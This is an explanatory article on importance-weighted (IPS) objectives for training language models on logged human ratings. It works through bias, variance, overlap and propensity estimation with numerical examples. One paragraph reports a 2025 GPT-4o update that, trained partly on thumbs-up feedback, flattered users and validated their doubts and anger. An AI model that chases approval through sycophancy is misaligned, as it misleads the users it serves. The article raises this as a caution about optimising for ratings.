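# Importance-weighted objectives for training language models on logged human ratings: bias and variance

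## What is being optimised when a language model learns from logged ratings?

Companies and researchers hold large collections, or logs, of texts with human ratings, such as crowd workers' scores, shoppers' stars and chatbot users' thumbs-ups. A developer can use such a log to train a language model to write texts that people like better, even if a different system wrote the logged texts. But the ratings are for the old system's texts, and the developer wants to know how people would rate the new model's. Inverse propensity weighting is a statistical correction that gives a logged rating more weight when the new model would write that text more often than the old system did. On long texts, the corrected average can vary so much from one log to the next that it is useless, so most practical methods allow some systematic error to make the average steadier.

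### A language model as a policy

A language model receives a prompt and writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the next token is a random draw from those probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y1 | x) × π(y2 | x, y1) × … × π(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

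Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and T is the number of tokens in y. If the tokens of a three-token reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word policy for any rule that gives the probability of each possible output for an input. A language model is a policy in this sense, and papers on training language models, including *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), routinely write its probability for an output as the product above. Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can therefore compute how likely that model is to write any given text, including text that another system wrote.

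### What a log contains

Each log entry consists of a prompt, a text and a rating. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) takes as its standard case a chatbot's reply that the user rates thumbs up, recorded as 1, or thumbs down. The logging policy, π0, is whatever produced the texts, such as an earlier chatbot or a corpus from which researchers drew texts at random. The target policy, π, is the model that the developer wants to train or evaluate.

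Some logs have no prompts. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses datasets in which each text has one number recording a reader's response. In one, crowd workers judged whether comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab were hate speech. In another, respondents read short texts about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020 and then rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. Lin and colleagues found thousands of such datasets on the HuggingFace hub, but fewer than 50 with paired texts.

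Ratings from ordinary users look different from crowd workers' scores. The eBay data in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) consist of 69,412 machine-translated product titles with about 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale, and half of the titles have five stars. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, and every other message counts as a 0, which can mean indifference or dislike.

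### Ratings and comparisons

The best-known methods for training language models on human judgements use comparisons rather than single ratings. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Richemond and colleagues argue that comparisons cost more because paid raters generally have to make them, whereas users leave single ratings while using a product. But comparisons are easier to make consistently. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a rater may be unsure whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two replies is better.

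In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored each reply in a pair on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and by how much. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale evidently misses distinctions that people can make.

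Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that, at least in the standard model, adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged. A developer who has only comparisons can therefore learn that one reply beats another but not whether either is any good, so estimating an average rating requires data from individual ratings.

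Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which predicts a score r(x, y) for any reply y to a prompt x. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the usual objective, which also penalises KL divergence from a reference model to keep the new model near its starting point. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities.

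*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. For the policy π that maximises the RLHF objective, the difference in reward between two replies is proportional to the difference between their log-ratios, log(π(y | x)/πref(y | x)), where πref is the reference model. Substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an expression that contains only the two models' probabilities. Developers can then train the model on a fixed set of reply pairs without generating new replies.

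### The value of a policy

With ratings in place of comparisons, the goal has a simple statement. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, defines the value of a policy as

V(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y drawn from π(· | x)

where E denotes an average and r(x, y) is now the average rating that people would give reply y to prompt x. In words, the value is the average rating of the model's own texts. Lin and colleagues are more explicit about whose ratings count. Their average runs over everyone in a population, including all the people who never saw the text, and so it rests on ratings that mostly do not exist. Training then means searching for the policy with the highest value.

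A high value of the objective means only that people rate the texts highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. The company attributed this behaviour to several modifications combined and thought the user feedback had probably amplified it.

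The direct way to measure V(π) is to have people use the model and rate what it writes. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, observe that practitioners do this with A/B tests, in which different users get different systems. Han and colleagues ran one with three versions of Meta's chatbot, on at least a million prompts each, and the version trained hardest to earn heart reactions received 28% more of them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how their company, Cursor, also trains its coding model on users' responses to the current version. Cursor can deploy an updated model about every five hours, so the ratings nearly always concern the model being trained.

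Few developers have enough traffic to A/B test every candidate model. Training also passes through many intermediate policies, each with its own value (the runs of Han and colleagues took about 10,000 steps), and nobody can run an A/B test at every step. A log, by contrast, already exists, and a developer can reuse it for any number of candidate models.

A log contains ratings only for the texts that the logging policy produced. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, the developer can grade any output against a known correct answer. Researchers call logged ratings of this kind bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine just played. Swaminathan and Joachims describe such data as biased, because outputs the logging policy was more likely to produce are over-represented, and incomplete, because feedback on the alternatives is missing.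 Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, face the same problem in a system that picks a prompt for a frozen language model to personalise its sentences. Each user sees the sentence from only one prompt, so the log doesn't show whether they would have clicked on the sentence from another.

### An example with three replies

Suppose there is only one prompt, with three possible replies, and all readers give the same rating to any given reply.

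| Reply | Rating | Probability under logging policy π0 | Probability under target policy π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The target policy's value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.76. A developer with only the log does not see this number.

Averaging the logged ratings estimates the value of the logging policy. In a long log, the average is 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.535. This calculation does not use the target policy's probabilities, so the result is the same for every target policy and cannot guide the model's training. If the log has been resampled, the average can differ even from the logging policy's value. Han and colleagues oversampled messages with a heart until these made up 10% of their reward model's training data, so the average label in that dataset is 0.10 by construction.

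The developer could instead train a new model to reproduce the logged replies, weighting each by its rating, but this barely improves on the logging policy. The new model's probabilities are proportional to π0 times the rating, or about 0.75 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.08 for C, which gives a value of 0.55. Reply A has the lowest rating but still dominates because the old system wrote it so often. The probabilities are the same if each rating in the table is the share of readers who press thumbs up and the developer trains only on replies with a thumbs up. If the ratings are fixed, the developer can do better by keeping only replies rated 0.9, which leaves only C, the best choice. This stricter filter isn't possible with thumbs-up data, which has no grade above a thumbs up.

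Imitation also does not estimate the value of a policy. It maximises the rating times the natural logarithm of the model's probability for the text, averaged over the logged examples. This average is −0.81 for the target policy and −0.39 for the logging policy, so the logging policy scores higher even though its value is lower (0.535 against 0.76).

The example also assumes that all readers agree. Confounding occurs when an outside factor affects both which texts people read and how they rate them. In Lin and colleagues' example, people who use hate speech are more likely to read it and to rate it highly, so a model that learns from their ratings may keep producing it.

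### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a rule for estimating V(π) from a log. If the logging policy ran again, it would produce a different log, and the estimate would change slightly. The estimator's bias is its average over such repeated logs minus V(π). Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much the estimate depends on which log was collected.

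Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, combines the two. Write V̂ for the estimate and split its error into two parts:

V̂ − V(π) = (V̂ − E[V̂]) + (E[V̂] − V(π))

The first bracket changes from log to log and averages to zero, while the second is a constant, the bias. When one squares the sum and takes the average, the cross term vanishes and what remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance

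In the three-reply example, the plain average of logged ratings has a bias of 0.535 − 0.76 = −0.225, which squares to about 0.0506. Its variance is about 0.0083 divided by the number of entries, which is negligible for any log of reasonable size. A single fresh rating of one reply drawn from the target policy has no bias and a variance of 0.0304. As an estimate of the new model's value, that one rating has a lower mean squared error than the average of a million logged ratings, because collecting more entries reduces the variance but not the bias. Inverse propensity weighting removes this bias without any new ratings, but it usually increases the variance.

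## How does inverse propensity weighting make the objective unbiased?

### From surveys to logs

Survey statisticians developed the method for samples in which some units are more likely to appear than others, often by design. Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* give the example of estimating the number of job openings in a city. Most firms are small, but large firms strongly influence the total, so a surveyor does better to pick them more often. The plain average over the sampled firms is then too high. Dividing each firm's figure by the probability of picking that firm removes the bias.

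The notes also give an example with three farms, which produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, or 42 in total. A surveyor picks one farm, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and estimates the total by dividing that farm's output by its probability. The estimate is 36.67, 30 or 50. None of these equals the true total, but over many repetitions they average 0.3 × 36.67 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 42. The probabilities cancel because each farm's output is divided by the probability of picking that farm.

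De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, credit Hansen and Hurwitz (1943) with this result for samples that can include the same unit more than once. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) derived an estimator that divides by the probability that a unit is in the sample at all. Both results require known, non-zero probabilities. A log of texts is closer to the Hansen–Hurwitz case, since a system can write the same reply twice, but machine-learning researchers tend to credit Horvitz and Thompson, as Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) do in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*.

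A survey total counts every farm once, but the value of a policy weights each text by the probability that the policy would write it, so the multiplier changes from 1/π0(y) to π(y)/π0(y), the importance weight. Dudík and colleagues studied logs from settings such as internet advertising and evaluated policies that always pick the same action for a given input, so the weight is 1/π0 if the new policy would have picked the logged action and 0 if not. A year earlier, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, had dealt with advertising logs that lacked the logging probabilities. Earlier researchers had estimated the values of a few candidate policies and kept the best one. Swaminathan and Joachims instead trained a policy, using gradient descent to search an infinite family of policies that choose at random, as language models do.

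### The identity and the estimate

To keep the formulas short, leave out the prompt and write π(y) for the target policy's probability of text y, π0(y) for its propensity and r(y) for its average rating. Then

V(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y)

= Σ π0(y) × [π(y)/π0(y)] × r(y)

= E[w(y) × r(y)], with y drawn from π0

where the sums run over all possible texts. The first line is the definition of the value. The second multiplies and divides each term by π0(y), which changes nothing as long as π0(y) is above zero wherever π(y) is. The third gives the ratio its name, w(y), and uses the fact that a sum weighted by π0 is an average over texts from the logging policy. The value of the new model is now an average over the old system's texts.

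A log of n entries, with texts y1, …, yn and ratings r1, …, rn, gives the IPS estimate:

V̂(π) = (1/n) × [w(y1)r1 + w(y2)r2 + … + w(yn)rn]

The text in any one entry is y with probability π0(y), and people who read y rate it r(y) on average. The product of weight and rating therefore has expected value Σ π0(y)w(y)r(y), which is V(π) by the identity above. The mean of this product over n entries has the same expected value, so the objective is unbiased for a log of any size. With prompts, the same argument applies to each prompt separately, and the overall objective is unbiased if the prompts in the log come from the same distribution as those the new model will receive.

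Dudík and colleagues tested IPS for bias on nine public classification datasets, where the correct labels are known. They trained a classifier and measured its real error rate on test data. Then they revealed, for each example, only whether one label, picked uniformly at random, was correct. Over 500 repetitions, the IPS estimates of the error rate showed no bias. Estimates from a fitted model of the errors had a much larger bias.

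The guarantee of unbiasedness holds for a policy chosen without using the log. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that importance sampling is no longer unbiased if the target policy depends on the same samples. Training on a log creates this dependence, so an unbiased estimate for the trained model requires data that was not used in training.

### The three replies again

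In the earlier example the plain average of the log was 0.535, while the target policy's value was 0.76. Weighting gives the following:

| Reply | Rating | Importance weight | Weight × rating | Share of the log | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2/0.80 = 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2/0.15 ≈ 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6/0.05 = 12 | 10.8 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

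The contributions add up to 0.76, as they should, but reply C makes up 5% of the log and 71% of the estimate. In a log of 20 entries, the most likely mix is 16 As, 3 Bs and one C, which gives an estimate of 0.76. If the C were another A, the estimate would be 0.23. If one of the As were a second C, it would be 1.29, higher than any rating in the table. About 36% of 20-entry logs contain no C.

The variance of a single weighted rating is about 5.36, compared with 0.0083 for an unweighted one. But the plain average has a squared bias of 0.0506 that does not shrink as the log grows, so the IPS estimate has the lower mean squared error once the log has at least 106 entries. That is a small log, but this example has only three possible texts and a largest weight of 12.

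### Causal preference optimization

Lin and colleagues apply the method to language models and call it causal preference optimization (CPO). They assume that each person i has a rating Ri(y) that they would give after reading any possible text y. These ratings are potential outcomes, a standard device in causal inference. The average of Ri(y) over the population is r(y), and V(π) follows from r(y) as before.

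Lin and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 states that, under certain conditions, V(π) equals the average of w(y) times the observed rating, over texts from the logging policy and readers from the population. The definition of V(π) involves ratings that nobody gave, but this expression uses only quantities that a log can record. Their Theorem 4.2 states that the IPS estimate from a randomised experiment with known propensities equals V(π) on average. The proof is the one above with an extra average over readers, and it needs four assumptions.

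Researchers must assign texts to readers at random, so that the text a person gets does not depend on how that person would rate any text. Suppose half the population would rate a hateful comment 1 and the other half 0, so that r(y) = 0.5. If readers receive comments at random, the ratings of this comment average 0.5. If only people who would rate it 1 choose to read it, the ratings average 1. Importance weighting does not correct this error, because the weight depends on the text and not on the reader.

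The developer must also know the propensities. If each worker gets one text picked uniformly at random from a corpus of 1,000, every text has a propensity of 1/1,000. Errors in the propensities bias the estimate, and Dudík and colleagues show that the size of the bias depends on the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. If a developer believes the propensity of reply C is 0.10 when it is 0.05, the weight drops from 12 to 6 and the estimate averages 0.49 instead of 0.76.

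Overlap requires that the target policy never write a text whose propensity is zero. If the old system had written only A and B, in any proportions, the estimate would average 0.22 no matter how long the log was, because C's contribution of 0.54 would be missing. Lin and colleagues expect that overlap will rarely be a problem in practice, partly because developers often fine-tune the model on similar texts first, but this is a strong claim when the log comes from a finite corpus.

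Finally, the text shown to one reader must not affect another reader's rating. This is probably true when workers rate alone, but probably not when people rate comments in a thread after seeing how others reacted.

The list includes nothing about how ratings depend on the text. A reward model has to get this relationship right, while the IPS estimate uses the ratings as they are. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) names this as the method's main strength and applies the method to rankings instead of ratings. A model produces a ranked list of replies, a person reorders it, and the model's value is the probability that its top reply is also the person's favourite. The weight is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole ranked list.

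Bhargava and colleagues also derive a second unbiased estimate. If people's preferences depend on which replies are in the list and not on their order, the weight can be the ratio of probabilities for the unordered set, which reduces the variance. When the list contains every possible reply, all of these weights equal 1. Because more than one estimate is unbiased, developers can look for one with lower variance. Any of these estimates can serve as a training objective, and Bhargava and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the new model close to the logging policy. The resulting models were comparable to those from RLHF and DPO.

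### The gradient

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the objective fastest, which is the gradient, written ∇. The ratings and propensities do not depend on the parameters, so only π(y) changes. By the chain rule ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), and dividing both sides by π0(y) gives ∇w(y) = w(y)∇log π(y). Therefore

∇V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ w(yi) × ri × ∇log π(yi)

The average of this expression over repeated logs is the gradient of the true value, by the same cancellation as before. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) derives the same form for reinforcement learning, with a measure of relative reward in place of the rating.

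The vector ∇log π(yi) is the direction that makes text yi more likely. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the logged texts averages this vector with a multiplier of 1 for every text, good or bad. Imitation weighted by ratings uses the multiplier ri. The IPS gradient uses w(yi) × ri, and the developer must recompute w(yi) as the model changes. REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, draws new texts from the current model and collects ratings for them. The logging policy and the target policy are then the same, so w = 1 and the multiplier is the rating.

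At the start of training, if the model is a copy of the logging policy, every weight is 1 and the IPS gradient is identical to that of rating-weighted imitation. They separate as the model moves away. Suppose the three-reply model has one adjustable score for each reply and gets its probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. When the model has reached the target policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the average gradients for the three scores are:

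| Method | Source of texts | Multiplier | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | log | 1 | +0.600 | −0.050 | −0.550 |
| Rating-weighted imitation | log | r | +0.293 | −0.017 | −0.276 |
| IPS | log | w × r | −0.052 | −0.032 | +0.084 |
| REINFORCE | current model | r | −0.052 | −0.032 | +0.084 |

Both kinds of imitation pull the model back towards A. The IPS gradient keeps moving the model towards C, and on average it equals the gradient REINFORCE would compute from new ratings.

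Texts that the current model is very unlikely to write have weights close to zero, so they have almost no influence on the IPS gradient even if readers rated them highly. Supervised fine-tuning gives these texts as much weight as any other. REINFORCE has the same weakness as IPS because it rarely samples them.

### Two meanings of "surrogate objective"

Lin and colleagues call the IPS estimate a surrogate objective because it replaces a value that nobody can compute directly. For any policy that satisfies the assumptions, the estimate equals the policy's true value on average, however far the policy is from the logging policy.

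In reinforcement learning, "surrogate" usually refers to a more local objective. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) considers a policy that takes a series of actions, each in some state. For a language model, an action is the next token and the state is the prompt with the tokens so far. The advantage of an action is how much better the average outcome is if the old policy takes that action and then continues as usual, compared with its average outcome from the same state. The paper's surrogate is the old policy's value plus the new policy's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits.

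The surrogate does not account for the new policy visiting other states. It matches the true value, and the gradient of the true value, only where the two policies coincide. Schulman and colleagues show that the true value can fall below the surrogate by at most a constant times the square of the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any state. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the surrogate as a first-order approximation, which is reliable only for small updates.

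A two-token reply shows the difference. Suppose each token is a or b, and readers rate the reply 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they match. The old policy picks each token with probability 0.5, so its value is 0.5. A new policy picks b with probability 0.9 both times, so its value is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In the surrogate, both first tokens have an advantage of zero, because the old policy picks the second token at random either way. For the second token, b has an advantage of +0.5 after a and −0.5 after b, and these cancel because the old policy starts with a and b equally often. The surrogate therefore stays at 0.5. The IPS average, which weights whole replies, is exactly 0.18.

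Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, also uses a surrogate of this local kind. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the average over steps t of

ρt × At, where ρt = π(action | state)/πold(action | state)

and At is an estimate of the advantage. They then replace each term by the smaller of ρt × At and the same product with ρt limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the new policy makes that action 20% more likely. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that this removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them.

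The 2017 experiments used seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with a limit of ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version without any limit or penalty averaged −0.39, largely because training made the policy much worse than random on one task. PPO also collects new data from the current policy at every round, so πold stays close to the policy being trained, whereas CPO's logging policy stays the same throughout training, however far the model moves from it.

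The two meanings coincide if the whole text counts as a single action. There are then no later states for the new policy to change, and the average of ratio times advantage differs from V(π) only by a constant. Lin and colleagues use this form to compare CPO with RLHF, writing PPO's policy objective, without the limit on the ratio, as the ratio for a whole completion times its reward. PPO then differs from CPO in its data. Its completions come from a reference language model and its rewards from a reward model, whereas CPO uses logged texts and people's ratings.

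### The ratio in DPO

DPO also contains ratios of probabilities, but it uses them differently. For a preferred reply y+ and a rejected reply y−, training maximises

log σ(β × [log(π(y+)/πref(y+)) − log(π(y−)/πref(y−))])

where β sets how strongly the method penalises distance from the reference model. The denominators come from that penalty. They are not propensities, and the reference model need not have written either reply. Nor does the ratio multiply a rating to correct for how often a text appears in the log.

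Lin and colleagues see a resemblance, since both methods make texts with good outcomes more likely. They suggest that one could perhaps derive DPO's objective from theirs for paired data, but leave the derivation to future work. The two objectives can differ in how they treat a drop in the preferred reply's probability. Suppose the reference model gives both replies a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred reply to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. DPO's objective improves, because the preferred reply is now five times as likely as the rejected one. In an IPS estimate, the preferred reply's weight halves, and so does its contribution to the value.

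## Are the logging probabilities known, and do they cover what the model will write?

### A corpus as a logging policy

Lin and colleagues give an example in which each reader gets a random text from a corpus of n texts. Every text in the corpus then has a known propensity of 1/n, but any other string has a propensity of zero, and a language model can write practically any string.

Suppose the corpus has 1,000 comments of 50 tokens each, and the model gives a typical token in them a probability of 0.1. The model then writes any particular comment with probability of about 10^−50, and some comment from the corpus with probability of about 10^−47, so practically all of its probability is on texts that nobody has rated.

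Over repeated logs, the IPS estimate now averages

Σ π0(y) × [π(y)/π0(y)] × r(y) = Σ π(y) × r(y), summed over the corpus texts only

This is the probability that the model reproduces a corpus text word for word, multiplied by the average rating of the texts it reproduces. If ratings run from 0 to 1, the product is at most 10^−47 here, however much people would like what the model writes. Training can raise it only by making the model more likely to reproduce well-rated texts from the corpus.

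The part of the value that is missing from this sum is the bias. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call outputs with zero propensity unsupported and show that

bias = −Σ π(y) × r(y), summed over the unsupported texts

In the three-reply example, this was −0.54 when the old system never wrote C. Sachdeva and colleagues also prove that the expected average importance weight and the model's total probability of unsupported texts add up to 1. An average weight far below 1, such as the 10^−47 in the corpus example, therefore suggests that the model gives unsupported texts a lot of probability. In a short log, though, the average can also be low because a supported text is missing by chance. A log of 17 As and 3 Bs has an average weight of 0.41 even if C has support.

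Lin and colleagues write that a developer could in principle constrain the model to enforce overlap. With a finite corpus, the constrained model could only pick from existing texts. Fine-tuning on similar texts, one reason they expect overlap to hold without the constraint, would not help much. In the example, fine-tuning would have to raise the typical token's probability from 0.1 to about 0.86 before half of the model's output came from the corpus, and by then the model would have largely memorised the corpus.

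Their expectation is more plausible if the logging policy is the whole population that produced the corpus, such as everyone who posts on Reddit and Gab. These people could write many of the comments that a fine-tuned model would write, but nobody knows the probability of any of them. The unbiasedness theorem requires both known propensities and overlap, but overlap fails when the developer knows the propensities and is plausible only when they are unknown.

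The Hong Kong data are a partial exception. Researchers built each text from two or three of seven themes, drawing a random passage for each theme from a pool of about 20. If every theme has its own pool, roughly 290,000 texts are possible, and their probabilities can be computed. That is far more texts than an ordinary corpus has, but a tiny fraction of those a language model can write.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a weaker form of overlap. If ratings depend only on features of a text, such as its truthfulness or tone, the data need to cover the combinations of features rather than every string. This helps a reward model generalise, but an IPS weight still compares the probabilities of exact strings. Data can also cover these combinations poorly. In one experiment, reward models trained on replies whose truthfulness and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.9 picked the better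 reply in 57.8% of test pairs where the correlation was negative. Models trained on uncorrelated data did so in 64.5% of pairs.

### What training does where the log has no data

In the IPS average, an unsupported text counts as if its rating were zero. Training therefore steers the model away from unsupported texts when ratings run from 0 to 1, because zero is then the worst possible rating, and towards them when ratings run from −1 to 0, because zero is then the best.

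Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with ratings from −1 to 0, a good policy with a value of −0.1 and a bad one with a value of −0.7. The bad policy produces unsupported outputs with probability 0.6, and all of them are rated −1. The estimate of its value leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and comes to −0.1, so the two policies look equally good even with an infinitely long log. In general, the loss from picking the wrong policy can be as large as the range of the ratings times the highest probability any candidate policy gives to unsupported outputs.

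In experiments on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, researchers sharpened the logging policy and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero, much as some language-model sampling settings remove unlikely tokens. Policies trained with plain IPS became less accurate as the share of unsupported outputs grew, and this effect was much worse when the ratings were shifted to run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1.

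Forbidding the new policy from producing unsupported outputs did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best output. For a language model, it also means running the old model alongside the new one at every use. Filling in the missing ratings with a reward model worked well if the reward model was good. Limiting the new policy's total probability of unsupported outputs, by keeping the average weight close to 1, did well on both datasets and needed no reward model. But the number of log entries needed to guarantee this limit grows with the inverse square of the smallest propensity, so it would exceed 10^100 for texts with propensities around 10^−50.

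### Propensities from a second language model

For their own runs, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on the experimental texts and used its probabilities as propensities instead of 1/n. The importance weight is then a ratio between two language models' probabilities for the same text. It should start near 1, because training also began from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the task's texts.

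This makes the objective usable, but the unbiasedness theorem no longer covers it. Write π̂0 for the estimated propensity. The IPS estimate now averages

Σ π0(y) × [π(y)/π̂0(y)] × r(y) = Σ π(y) × r(y) × [π0(y)/π̂0(y)]

Subtracting the value gives the bias that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*, derive:

bias = Σ π(y) × r(y) × [π0(y)/π̂0(y) − 1]

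If the estimated logging probability of a text is half the true value, the text gets twice the weight it should. The weight is a product of ratios over all the tokens in the text, so small errors in the same direction compound. An estimate that is 5% too low at each of 100 tokens makes the weight about 169 times too large.

The estimate is therefore unbiased only if the fine-tuned Llama model matches the probabilities of the source that produced the texts, or if its errors cancel. Nobody can check this for Reddit comments. A model fine-tuned on the texts it scores also probably gives them higher probabilities than it would give new texts from the same source, which makes the weights too small.

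Lin and colleagues justify the estimated propensities by analogy with Jaroslav Hájek's 1971 estimator. A text's share of a sample can differ by chance from its theoretical probability. If a log of the three replies contains 15 As, 3 Bs and 2 Cs, for example, reply C has a propensity of 0.05 but makes up 0.10 of the log, and the IPS estimate is 1.29 instead of 0.76. Hájek's estimator divides by the average weight in the log, here 1.59, which gives 0.82. If the developer uses each reply's share of the log as its propensity, C's weight drops from 12 to 6 and the estimate is exactly 0.76.

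Using these shares reduces the variance over all logs of 20 entries from 0.27 to about 0.07. It adds a bias of −0.20, because logs without a C still lack its contribution. The mean squared error still falls from 0.27 to 0.11.

It is less clear that this argument applies to text. The shares in that argument are informative because the same replies recur often. In a large corpus where each comment has one reader, every comment's share is 1/n, the same as its known propensity. The Llama model instead estimates how likely the comment is as a piece of writing. Using that estimate may well make training more stable, but the published results include no run with 1/n for comparison.

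Low estimated probabilities are the least reliable, because the log has few examples similar to those outputs. Errors in them also distort the weights most, because the estimated probability is in the denominator. In the KuaiRec recommendation dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that rarer items had lower and more uncertain estimated probabilities. Their remedy, uncertainty-aware IPS, multiplies each weight by a correction factor. The method computes a confidence interval for the true probability, then picks the factor that minimises an upper bound on the mean squared error for the worst probability in that interval. Very large weights shrink as the uncertainty grows, while moderate ones increase.

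The gains from uncertainty-aware IPS were small. In one synthetic test, 56.1% of the top five recommendations were correct with this method, compared with 55.2% with a simple cap on the weights and 55.5% with supervised learning that used no weights. All the tests concerned recommendations, where the system picks from a list of items rather than from all possible texts.

Strehl and colleagues had earlier used a simpler safeguard, replacing any estimated propensity below a floor τ with τ. If a policy always picks the same output for a given input, and every output it picks has a true propensity of at least τ, this safeguard keeps the bias to at most the typical error in the estimated propensities divided by τ. For whole texts, τ might have to be as low as 10^−50, and the errors would have to be even smaller for the bound to be useful.

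### Sampling settings and model versions

When a language model wrote the logged texts, the developer can compute the model's probabilities instead of estimating them. But the propensity must be the probability with which the system picked the text, and most chatbots do not sample directly from the model's probabilities. With top-p sampling, the system keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the probabilities of those it kept.

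Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and p is 0.9. The system keeps the first three, which add up to 0.95, and divides their probabilities by 0.95. Any reply that contains the fourth token has a propensity of zero, however likely its other tokens are. If the developer records the original probabilities by mistake, the recorded value for each token is 5% too low. Over 100 such tokens, the error again grows to a factor of 169.

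A low temperature has a milder effect. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results, so likely tokens become more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2 and the fourth token's probability falls from 0.05 to about 0.007. The log still has overlap, but replies with this token are rare in it and get large weights. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most likely token.

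Logs may also mix replies from several versions of a system. Strehl and colleagues show that a developer can treat the versions as a single logging policy whose probabilities are the averages over the log. A system that always shows A on one day and always shows B on the next is equivalent to one that picks each with probability 0.5, if both days have the same number of users and the same mix of inputs. Changing versions can therefore improve overlap. The developer can compute these averages only if the company kept every version and recorded how many replies each wrote. Otherwise the developer has to estimate them, which introduces the errors described above.

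### Systems that always show their top output

Production systems often show only their most likely output, so that users don't see inferior ones (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*). The shown output then has a propensity of 1 and every other output has a propensity of 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000^100 possible outputs of 100 tokens.

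Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, show that evaluating a new policy can be impossible when the logging policy chooses its actions based on the input. Suppose a system always answers one prompt with A and another with B. Its log would be the same whether people would rate B highly or poorly as an answer to the first prompt, so no estimator can use the log to evaluate a policy that gives this answer. The paper offers a method for systems that ignore the input, such as one that shows its replies in a fixed rotation, but a translation system cannot ignore the sentence it translates.

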